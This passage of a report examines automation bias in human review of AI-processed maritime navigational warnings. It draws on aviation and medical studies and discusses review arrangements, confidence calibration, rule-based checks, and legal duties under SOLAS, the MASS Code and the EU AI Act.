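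Professional pilots made errors of commission too. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, according to Aviation Today. They could have checked five other indicators for signs of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. An officer's memory of checking the original warning may therefore be poor evidence that the check took place.

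### When errors are rare

People who check the output of good software see few mistakes, and people are worse at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they also decided faster that a display had none, which suggests they gave up the search too soon.

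The effect may be stronger for even rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have been less familiar with the rarest items, and a reviewer who has never seen a warning about a volcanic eruption would have the same problem.

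Suppose software extracts the positions from 10,000 warnings and gets 1% of them, or 100, wrong. A reviewer who misses 7% of the errors lets 7 through, and one who misses 30% lets 30 through. A company that tested its reviewers on a batch in which half the positions were wrong could expect 7 missed errors and get 30. If better software then cut the errors to 10 and the reviewer found only 27% of them, about 7 would remain. That is still fewer than 30, but the reviewer would have caught only about 3.

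These rates come from people searching pictures, which is a different task from checking a latitude against its source. A reviewer who has to tick off six fields can't give up early as easily as someone scanning a picture. The rates are probably a better guide to how well a reviewer would search a long bulletin for a hazard that the software left out.

Some researchers do not accept that rarity itself causes people to miss targets. When some of them let participants correct their last answer, the participants caught their own mistakes, so they may have seen the target but responded too quickly. An officer who can dismiss alerts with one tap could make the same mistake, and an undo button would be a simple precaution.

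*Errors in visual search* reports that misses of clearly visible targets seem almost random. If so, two people who search independently and each miss about 30% of targets would both miss only about 9%. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts an experiment by Wolfe's group in which having two people search together didn't improve detection. A second reader may help only if neither reader knows what the other has found.

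### Doctors with wrong advice

Most recent experiments with language models come from medicine. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate a language model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. The researchers gave one group unaltered suggestions and the other group suggestions that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

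Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with faulty advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the faulty advice lowered scores on those by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong suggestion could be even larger. However, no group worked without the model, so it is unclear whether physicians did worse with faulty advice than they would have with none.

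The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment in which 223 health professionals diagnosed much more accurately with correct AI advice, but when the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell well below their unaided level.

Experience gives some protection against machine errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

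| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a much lower figure for pathologists, but that figure is a share of all assessments made with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct. In 560 such assessments, the experts changed from a right judgement to a wrong one 38 times, or 7%, and from wrong to right 29 times. The share of wrong advice that they followed must therefore have been higher than 7%. Time pressure didn't make changes from right to wrong more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

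#### Checking text that a model has written

An editor approving a drafted warning has a task similar to that of a doctor approving an AI-written reply to a patient. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which primary care doctors reviewed such replies, some with planted errors. On average, they missed two-thirds of the erroneous messages. The medical reference service epocrates reports that they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

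Results were better when researchers extracted data from medical studies, a task closer to filling in S-124 fields. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, versions of Anthropic's Claude extracted data from 63 studies and a person verified it. Of 9,341 items, 9.0% were wrong, compared with 11.0% when people did all the work. The rates of major errors were nearly equal (2.5% and 2.7%). The method saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

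People working with the model therefore did at least as well as people without it. But the most common error in both groups was leaving out an item, and the people checking the model's work still missed about one item in ten. Omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. The models, which ranged from Claude 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and a current model would probably omit less.

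Human review can also be very effective when errors are frequent. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition in health care, reports that human review cut significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. With errors that common, reviewers had little reason to assume that a note was correct.

The trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors copied from the chatbot. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from the notes of those who didn't. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but the comparison did not test whether doctors would have caught a planted error.

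### Remedies

#### Training and reminders

Skitka tested several simple remedies with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others were told that they had to. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

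Only the lesson about the two kinds of error helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but the lesson had no effect on omissions. Telling students that they must check, showing the word "Verify" and adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error.

The result for pairs is not conclusive. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, but the number varied so much that the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real fall to 1.4 in the pairs. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, although a second person on a ship's bridge would have other work too.

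More training does not guarantee that people will catch errors, since the physicians in Pakistan had just completed 20 hours of it. Holding people responsible may not help either. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

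#### Showing the source

One safeguard is to put the original text beside the software's version. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a similar safeguard in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions about skin diseases. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

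The sources made the physicians more willing to follow both good and bad advice.

| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians decided which sources were supportive, so the comparison wasn't randomised. Harder questions may have produced both more convincing sources and less confident physicians. The second row also covers only 48 decisions.

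*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier experiments that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A medical source usually needs interpretation, but an officer can check a position in a navigational warning by looking for the same digits, such as 15-35.6S, in the original text. Showing the source should therefore work well for positions and times. It will help less with a translation from a language the officer can't read, and not at all with a warning that the software has hidden.

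#### Judging first

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't eliminate it. Chanda's physicians always answered first, and they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. In a randomised trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, so the order may matter less than one would expect.

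An officer who has to read a warning and plot its position before seeing the software's version saves no time. This might still be worth doing for a few messages, such as reports of new wrecks near the route.

#### Displaying confidence

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a remedy for automation bias and, like the Pakistani trial, included faulty advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

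The researchers didn't test the parts separately, so the average accuracy figure may have contributed nothing. The traffic light was based on ratings from three models from different developers, so it showed more than ChatGPT's own confidence. Those models could detect errors the researchers had inserted. They might be worse at detecting a model's own mistakes, since other models may make the same ones. If they missed such a mistake, an officer would see a wrong position with a green light beside it.

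In visual search experiments, people who received a cue that a target was unlikely missed more targets, much as they did when targets really were rare. A label of "99% certain" on every field might similarly make reviewers careless and lead them to miss more errors.

#### Planting known errors

A supervisor could add known errors to a reviewer's work so that mistakes seem less rare. In the closest test, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection improved only when the group inserted short periods with many targets and told people whether their answers were right. This method also increased false alarms.

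If 10 of 1,000 extracted positions are wrong, a supervisor would have to add about 100 more wrong ones to raise the share of errors from 1% to 10%, which would give the reviewer 10% more to read. The supervisor could then count how many of the planted errors the reviewer caught, which is otherwise hard to measure. Planting errors would be reckless on a ship under way, and anywhere else someone would have to remove them all after the review, because any that reached a broadcast would be a false warning.

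### How much applies to a duty officer

A limited search found no simulator or field studies of ships' officers working with AI alerts or under heavy alarm loads, although some may exist. Based on the results from cockpits and clinics, officers would very likely make both kinds of error, but those results don't show how often.

Officers have some advantages over the people in these experiments. The students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge before it reset, whereas a ship may receive a warning hours before it reaches the hazard. A doctor can find a wrong diagnosis plausible even after careful thought, but an officer can detect a wrong latitude by comparing it with the warning's text. Officers also have their own lives at stake, though the pilots with years of practice in taking such alarms seriously still shut down a healthy engine.

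Other differences make it harder for the officer to catch errors. The students' gauges were on the same screen as the aid, while an officer may have to walk across the bridge or open a menu to see the original message. The aids in most of these experiments also failed often, while a program on board might work perfectly for months. Simulator experiments suggest that seeing an aid fail changes people's behaviour more than a long run of good results, so an officer who has never seen a failure may check very little.

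The medical trials also provide little evidence about warnings that software omits, because the doctors received advice on every case. Skitka's 1999 experiment with students is still the best guide to what happens when a program fails to report a wreck. Researchers could repeat it in a bridge simulator with only 40 officers, 20 using alert software that omitted one relevant warning and 20 using only the ordinary NAVTEX printout. If 41% of the first group and 3% of the second missed the hazard, as the students did, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

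## How human review is arranged and who is responsible

The number of missed warnings depends on how carefully reviewers check messages and on which messages they see. Whoever sets up the system decides which messages reviewers see, often with their working hours in mind.

### Four ways to divide the reading

Suppose a shipping company runs 100,000 messages a year through a classifier, and 1,000 of them matter to its ships. The classifier misses 1% of the relevant messages, or 10, and raises false alarms on 2% of the others, or 1,980. In total, it flags 2,970 messages and discards 97,030. The company's human reviewer, working alone, would miss 10% of the relevant messages. All these rates are invented.

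| Arrangement | Messages the reviewer reads | Relevant messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 10 |
| Reviewer reads everything, and either reader can raise an alert | 100,000 | 1 |
| Reviewer reads everything and has the last word | 100,000 | 100 |
| Reviewer reads only the alerts and can dismiss them | 2,970 | 109 |
| Classifier keeps its alerts and refers 3,000 doubtful messages | 3,000 | About 5 |
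| Reviewer samples 1,000 discarded messages | 1,000 | About 10 |

#### Approving every output

Multiplying the two miss rates (1% × 10%) gives 0.1%, or one missed message a year. A company can claim that figure only if the reviewer reads every original message, which would take 1,667 hours at a minute each, about a year's work.

To miss fewer relevant messages, the company has to send out an alert whenever either the classifier or the reviewer considers a message relevant. Giving the reviewer the last word, as many companies would because it sounds safer, can increase the number missed. Suppose there are 1,000 relevant messages and the classifier finds 990 of them. A reviewer who reads every message, decides independently and misses 10% of relevant ones would find about 9 of the 10 that the classifier missed, but would reject about 99 of the 990 it found. The company would then miss about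 100 relevant messages, compared with 10 if it had no reviewer.

The calculation also assumes that the classifier and the reviewer make their mistakes independently. Suppose 5% of the relevant messages are badly garbled. The classifier misses a fifth of these and nothing else, so its miss rate is still 1%. The reviewer misses 60% of the garbled messages and about 7% of the clear ones, which is still 10% overall. The share of relevant messages that both miss is now 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.6%, six times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent.

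Seeing the classifier's verdict also makes the reviewer more likely to repeat its errors. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment missed 41% of the events that their aid failed to flag. At that rate, the reviewer would catch only about 6 of the classifier's 10 misses. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore hide the verdict until the reviewer has decided.

#### Reading only the alerts

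Reviewing only the alerts takes about 50 hours a year, compared with 1,667 for reviewing every message. But it can't recover the 10 missed messages, because they are among the 97,030 that the reviewer never sees. Even a perfect reviewer would leave the miss rate at 1%, and a reviewer who wrongly dismissed 10% of the 990 correct alerts would raise it to 10.9%.

The 10% rate may be too pessimistic, since a third of the alerts are correct and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. A 2% rate would still bring the total to about 30 misses, three times the classifier's own. Reviewing alerts spares officers false alarms, and the company can limit the damage by letting the reviewer lower an alert's priority but not delete it.

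#### Referring doubtful messages

The company could instead use about the same 50 hours to have the reviewer read the 3,000 discarded messages with the highest scores. If 6 of the 10 misses are among them and the reviewer finds 90% of those, fewer than 5 misses remain. The classifier scored the other 4 too low to be included, so reviewing the 3,000 more carefully would not find them.

How well this works depends on how many misses have middling scores, which the company has to find out by checking old messages. It also depends on letting the classifier's alerts stand without review. If 100 correct but uncertain alerts went to the reviewer too, the reviewer would wrongly reject about 10 of them, more than the arrangement had gained.

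#### Sampling the discards

A random sample of 1,000 discarded messages has only about a 10% chance of including any of the 10 relevant messages that the classifier missed. Sampling is much better at detecting a serious fault. If an update caused the classifier to miss 30% of relevant messages, a sample of the same size would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer may find a missed message weeks after the ship has passed the hazard, so sampling protects later voyages more than the current one.

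The company is more likely to find wrongly discarded warnings if reviewers check a larger share of the discarded messages that contain WRECK, MINE or ADRIFT than of the routine forecasts. But a sample chosen this way doesn't give a simple estimate of the overall miss rate, so it makes sense to review a smaller random sample as well.

#### Expert review in SafeMTS

In the near-miss study by the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, experts labelled only about 1% of the records. They also reviewed the early results, and the team then added definitions, examples and descriptions of the crew's roles to the prompts. The model then processed the full set without an expert approving each record.

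That is a reasonable way to produce statistics, because the ranking of causes may hardly change if the model assigns the wrong cause to a few hundred near misses. But a ship that receives a wrong warning is not helped by the thousands of correct ones sent to others.

The team was more cautious about deleting records. It removed a report as a duplicate only if the vessel, time and description all matched another report exactly, and people checked the matches the computer found. The same caution would suit warnings, because two messages with almost the same text may concern different buoys.

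### Setting the limits for abstention

A company can decide which messages to refer by weighing the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a check, as in the earlier calculation. If it can't agree on those costs, it can start from old warnings instead.

The company might score 300 relevant warnings that were not used to train the classifier and find that the lowest score is 0.4%. The classifier then discards only messages that score below 0.4%. If future warnings resemble the old ones, the chance that more than 1% of the relevant ones will fall below this cutoff is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that it discards fewer than 1% of relevant warnings. To be equally confident that it discards fewer than 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 old warnings, the same number as in the earlier calculation of how much testing a system needs.

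The reviewer's time limits how many messages can be referred. If 8,000 messages a year score between 0.4% and the level that triggers an alert, the reviewer gets about 22 a day. If there is time for only 10, the company has to find more staff or raise the 0.4% limit and accept more misses. A referred message that nobody has opened is no more use to the ship than a discarded one, so the system should send it unreviewed after a set time.

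If someone wrongly marks a message as relevant and it scores 0.01%, that one label lowers the limit to 0.01%, and the reviewer may get thousands of extra messages. Rereading the few lowest-scoring warnings before setting the limit can catch such mistakes. The company should also set a separate limit for each kind of hazard, since 300 warnings that are nearly all about cyclones are little help in setting one for wrecks.

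### Calibrating a language model's confidence

Before an operator can use a language model's stated confidence, a developer has to calibrate it by collecting many answers labelled 99% confident and counting how many are right. If 940 of 1,000 extracted positions with that label are right, the system should treat the label as meaning 94%.

The correction can change whether the operator should check a position. Suppose a check counts as a loss of 1 unit and a wrong position as a loss of 50. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 2%. The stated confidence of 99% implies a 1% chance of error, so the operator would skip the check. Skipping it for those 1,000 positions would let through 60 errors, a loss of 3,000 units, compared with 1,000 for checking them all.

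If the model writes "99%" after every position, calibration doesn't help the operator choose which ones to check. The corrected figure of 94% would be accurate on average, but the 60 wrong positions in 1,000 would have the same figure as the 940 correct ones. Developers can try other signals, such as the probability the model gave to each digit, or how often it gives the same answer over several runs. These need calibrating as well, because a model that always reads minutes as decimals will repeat the same wrong position on every run.

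The developer has to repeat the count for each type of field, and again after changing the model or the prompt. A model that gets 99% of dates right at a stated confidence of 99% may get a much smaller share of end times right when it has to work them out from a sentence.

### Checks that need no language model

Many field errors break a simple rule that a few lines of ordinary code can test. The table shows four such rules, with mistakes they do not detect.

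| Rule | Error it catches | Error that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The position lies inside the named area | The wreck off Peru with a northern latitude | The Archer Point light 16 miles away on the same coast |
| The end comes after the start | Start and end swapped | Both times shifted by ten hours |
| The series has no missing numbers | A lost message between two others | Loss of the newest message |
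| A cancellation matches a warning on file | A cancellation with the wrong series name | A wrong number that belongs to another current warning |

The area rule needs a map with a boundary for each name. A tight boundary will reject correct positions just outside it, while a boundary around the whole of NAVAREA X would accept almost any wrong position on the Australian coast. A coastline check can also flag wrecks whose reported positions are on land, but it has to allow for lights, which are often on land.

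Correct messages can fail the time rule. Daily missile firings from 2200 to 0400 appear to end before they start, and so does work that runs from 30 December to 2 January if the program gives both dates the same year. The program has to recognise these patterns or refer the message to a person. If it swaps the times of the firings instead, it will show the area as closed from 0400 to 2200 and open while the firings take place.

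A gap in the numbering shows that a message is missing, but not what was in it. If a ship has NAVAREA warnings 341, 342 and 344, the program can prompt the officer to obtain 343. If 345 was the newest warning and never arrived, it leaves no gap, so the program also needs the in-force bulletin. On NAVTEX, some gaps are normal because a crew can switch off certain stations and subjects.

The cancellation rule can fail because a misread number may still match a current warning. Suppose a series has reached 345, 40 of its warnings are still in force, and the program misreads the number in a cancellation as some other number at random. There is about a 12% chance that this number belongs to a current warning, and the program would then delete a warning about a real hazard. The program could also compare the subject and place if the cancellation mentions them. If nothing matches, it should keep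 every warning and show the officer the cancellation.

These rules are useful partly because they fail for different reasons than a language model does. For example, a garbled sentence that confuses the model doesn't affect a check against the outline of Peru. The rules are closer to an independent second check than another language model would be, although they cover only a small part of each message.

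### How much attention an alert can demand

Software can do more with a message than hide it or sound an alarm. It could add the message to a list, highlight it on the chart, or keep sounding an alarm until the officer responds. On an uncrewed ship, it could change course. A designer can let the software take the milder steps on weak evidence and require stronger evidence, or a person's approval, for the more drastic ones.

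Miller and Durlik's PortGuard-AIS study (2026) applies such graded authority to alerts. It uses ship traffic data rather than text, so it can't show how well software would grade a sentence about a wreck. AIS, the system by which ships broadcast their identity and position, puts latitude in a numbered field, so a program doesn't have to find it in a sentence.

IMO's standard for bridge alerts grades them as emergency alarms, alarms, warnings or cautions. Its new code for autonomous ships, printed in the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), builds on that standard. If practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert. The system should keep the number of alerts low, especially high-priority ones, and give the operator enough information to understand the consequences.

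To apply the limit of one alert to text warnings, a program would have to recognise that a NAVTEX message and two satellite messages describe the same wreck. It can do this by matching their series and numbers. If it instead merges messages because they are worded alike, it might combine two wrecks and alert the officer to only one.

A low grade can hide a warning almost as effectively as a filter. If the software grades a new wreck as a caution, the message may sit below twenty others until the ship has passed. A simple safeguard is to let the software raise a message's original priority but never lower it. This leaves more alerts on the screen, and grading does not help with warnings that the software fails to recognise.

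### Duties ashore

Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a government that learns of a danger from a reliable source must promptly inform those concerned. Automation may help governments act promptly, but the need for reliability is a reason to check a model's draft, since a coordinator who broadcasts it unread may issue a prompt but unreliable warning.

The joint manual on maritime safety information, which IMO publishes with IHO and the World Meteorological Organization, sets out how coordinators should assess incoming reports, decide which to broadcast, draft the warnings and monitor the broadcasts. A program could assist with each step, but the coordinator remains responsible. About half of the manual's first revision, since superseded, consists of guidance and examples for different types of hazard. A reviewer could use such examples to check whether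 a model's draft has left out anything that a warning of that type should contain.

From 2028, a mistake made ashore may reach ships by more routes. In May 2026, IMO adopted amendments that require governments to broadcast safety information over every recognised satellite service operating in their area. The amendments enter into force on 1 January 2028 unless enough governments object by July 2027. A ship that loses one service may then still get the warning from another. But if all the services carry the same draft with a wrong latitude, an officer cannot detect the error by comparing them.

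National law determines whether a shipowner can sue over such a mistake, and some countries protect their authorities more than others. In the American case *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after a lighthouse went dark. The owners alleged that the Coast Guard had negligently failed to check the light, repair it or warn ships. The Supreme Court ruled that the government could be liable because mariners had come to rely on the light. By analogy, a coordinator who carelessly published a model's error could face a claim, though a court might treat drafting a warning differently from maintaining a light.

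### Duties on board

SOLAS requires every ship at sea to keep a radio watch for the safety broadcasts that cover its area. Before sailing, the master must also plan the voyage with up-to-date charts and publications, anticipating known hazards and bad weather. These duties still apply when the owner buys an alert program.

GMDSS broadcasts are the approved source of maritime safety warnings. A program that reads the UKHO website without error could be a useful extra, but a ship that relied on the website alone would be neglecting its radio watch.

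Under English law, a shipowner can be held responsible when its officers fail to use a written warning. In 2011, the container ship *CMA CGM Libra* ran aground while leaving the Chinese port of Xiamen. A Notice to Mariners had warned that some depths were less than charted, but the officers had not included this warning in the passage plan or marked it on the chart. In *Alize 1954 v Allianz Elementar* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that the defective plan had made the ship unseaworthy. It also held the owner responsible for the officers' negligence in preparing the plan and ruled that the owner could not escape its duty by delegating the work to them.

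The judgment doesn't deal with AI, but an owner who left the reading to a program would probably struggle to argue that the duty had passed to the program. A court might ask whether the owner had tested the program and whether the officers still read the notices. The owner could try to recover the loss from the software company, though contracts for such products often limit what a customer can claim. A note in the manual that a tool "supplements" official broadcasts is therefore important legally as well as practically.

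An owner also needs records to defend itself. A useful log would contain the original message, the software's output, the model version, the time the officer opened the alert and any change the officer made. Without the original message, an investigator couldn't tell whether the software had misread the warning or the coordinator had made the mistake.

### The code for autonomous ships

The voluntary International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), member states expect to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. The committee plans to set up a working group in December 2026 on how to gather experience with the voluntary code.

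The Code would not normally cover an alert program on an ordinary ship. Its preamble states that better automation alone doesn't make a ship autonomous, and the Code applies only where the flag state considers the other rules impracticable or insufficient. But an exact line is hard to draw, because the Code's definition of an autonomous process includes one that acquires or analyses information without human intervention. A filter that silently removes warnings from the officer's screen could fit this definition, even though it doesn't steer the ship.

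For ships that are covered, IMO recommends several safeguards that bear directly on text warnings.

| Provision in the Code | What it could mean for a navigational warning |
|---|---|
| Data for autonomous navigation should be machine-readable | Fields such as those in S-124 would be safer than a NAVTEX sentence |
| The master must approve any change to the voyage plan and verify its correctness | The software can propose a route around a wreck but can't adopt it alone |
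| Operators should be able to verify the accuracy of outputs at any time | They would need the original text, not just a mark on the chart |
| Logs should allow a complete reconstruction, including automated decisions, and last at least 30 days | The log should include the warning and the model's reading of it |

The Code doesn't define "machine-readable". A language model can read a NAVTEX message, so a manufacturer might argue that any text qualifies. If flag states accept that argument, the provision will exclude little besides scanned images.

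The master may work from a control centre ashore, but only if nobody is on board. One person must be responsible for the ship at any time and have the means to intervene. This makes approving route changes more realistic than it would be for a ship with no one in charge. However, if the control centre's staff supervise several ships, a storm can produce warnings for all of them at once. Under the Code, an approval given for one ship may need a new review if a second is added.

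A ship may also have to react when it has lost contact with the centre. The Code allows it to act to avoid grounding, and requires a predefined fallback state for conditions that the ship can't handle. A designer could treat a warning that the software can't interpret as such a condition, so that the software abstains and the ship slows down or keeps clear of the named area until the master has read the text. This works only if the software detects that it has failed to interpret the warning.

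Updating language models is also difficult, because a change that may affect the stability of a ship's software can count as a major modification and require an additional survey. A supplier that replaces its model every few months would have to freeze the version on board or have the ship surveyed repeatedly. Freezing it is probably better, since the operator would then know which version the test results apply to.

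The Code was written for cargo ships, so it may not apply to *Oceanus12*, the vessel in the Plymouth trial. Governments can apply it to autonomous ships under 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable, but they don't have to.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and the Act explicitly mentions automation bias. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that a new law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

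These oversight duties probably don't apply to most tools that read warnings. The Act's list of uses includes safety components in the management of road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity, but not shipping. A phone app for yachts or a program in a shipping company's office would therefore usually not be on the list.

Approved bridge equipment comes under a separate EU directive on marine equipment. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the oversight article doesn't apply directly to equipment covered by that directive. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules under the directive. A maker of an AI-based chart display might therefore face similar duties later, but they don't begin automatically in 2028.

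### How far to automate

Inmarsat broadcasts about 12 messages an hour worldwide, few enough for one person to read them all. Covering every hour of the year would take about five people, which a large shipping company or a coordinator could afford. Supporters of fuller automation often cite the volume of messages, but that argument is stronger when a company has to judge every message for each of 200 ships, or when the texts arrive in a dozen languages.

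Speed is a stronger reason to send an alert before review in some cases. A ship making 15 knots covers 5 nautical miles in the 20 minutes a reviewer ashore takes to approve an alert. If the message arrives in the evening and the reviewer starts work eight hours later, the ship has gone 120 nautical miles. A company could send the alert at once with the original text and the label "not yet reviewed", then correct it if necessary. This would work badly for official broadcasts, since some ships might receive the mistake but miss the correction.

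People who use AI at work also complain about the time they spend checking it. *Maritime Uses AI Every Day*, a September 2026 article in The Maritime Executive by the software company Marcura, presents a survey of maritime professionals. More than half spent at least an hour a week checking or correcting AI output, although 85% said AI still saved them time. Forty-seven percent said they would spend much less time checking an output if experience had shown it to be reliable.

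The survey is weak evidence about safety warnings because Marcura sells AI tools, the article doesn't state how many people answered, and the questions concerned commercial work such as contracts. Experience is also a poor guide to rare errors. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 100 outputs is still consistent with an error rate of about 3%, which may be acceptable for a draft e-mail but not for the position of a wreck. In the same survey, 80% of respondents wanted a named person to remain accountable for commercial decisions, however capable AI became.

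The strongest argument for automation is that software may become better than the reviewer. In the example of the 1,000 relevant messages, misses rose from 10 to 100 when a person had the final say. Requiring human approval would then lead to the loss of more ships than it saved. This argument depends on knowing the miss rates of both the software and the reviewer for the relevant kind of warning, and nobody has published either for navigational warnings.

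Until someone has measured its error rates, a company could give the software more freedom to add information than to remove it. An unnecessary alert takes an officer a minute or two to deal with, which is manageable if there aren't too many. Before the software cancels a warning, hides it or merges it with another, a person should check the proposed change against the original. On most days this would involve only a few messages, and for an uncrewed ship the person could do it from ashore.
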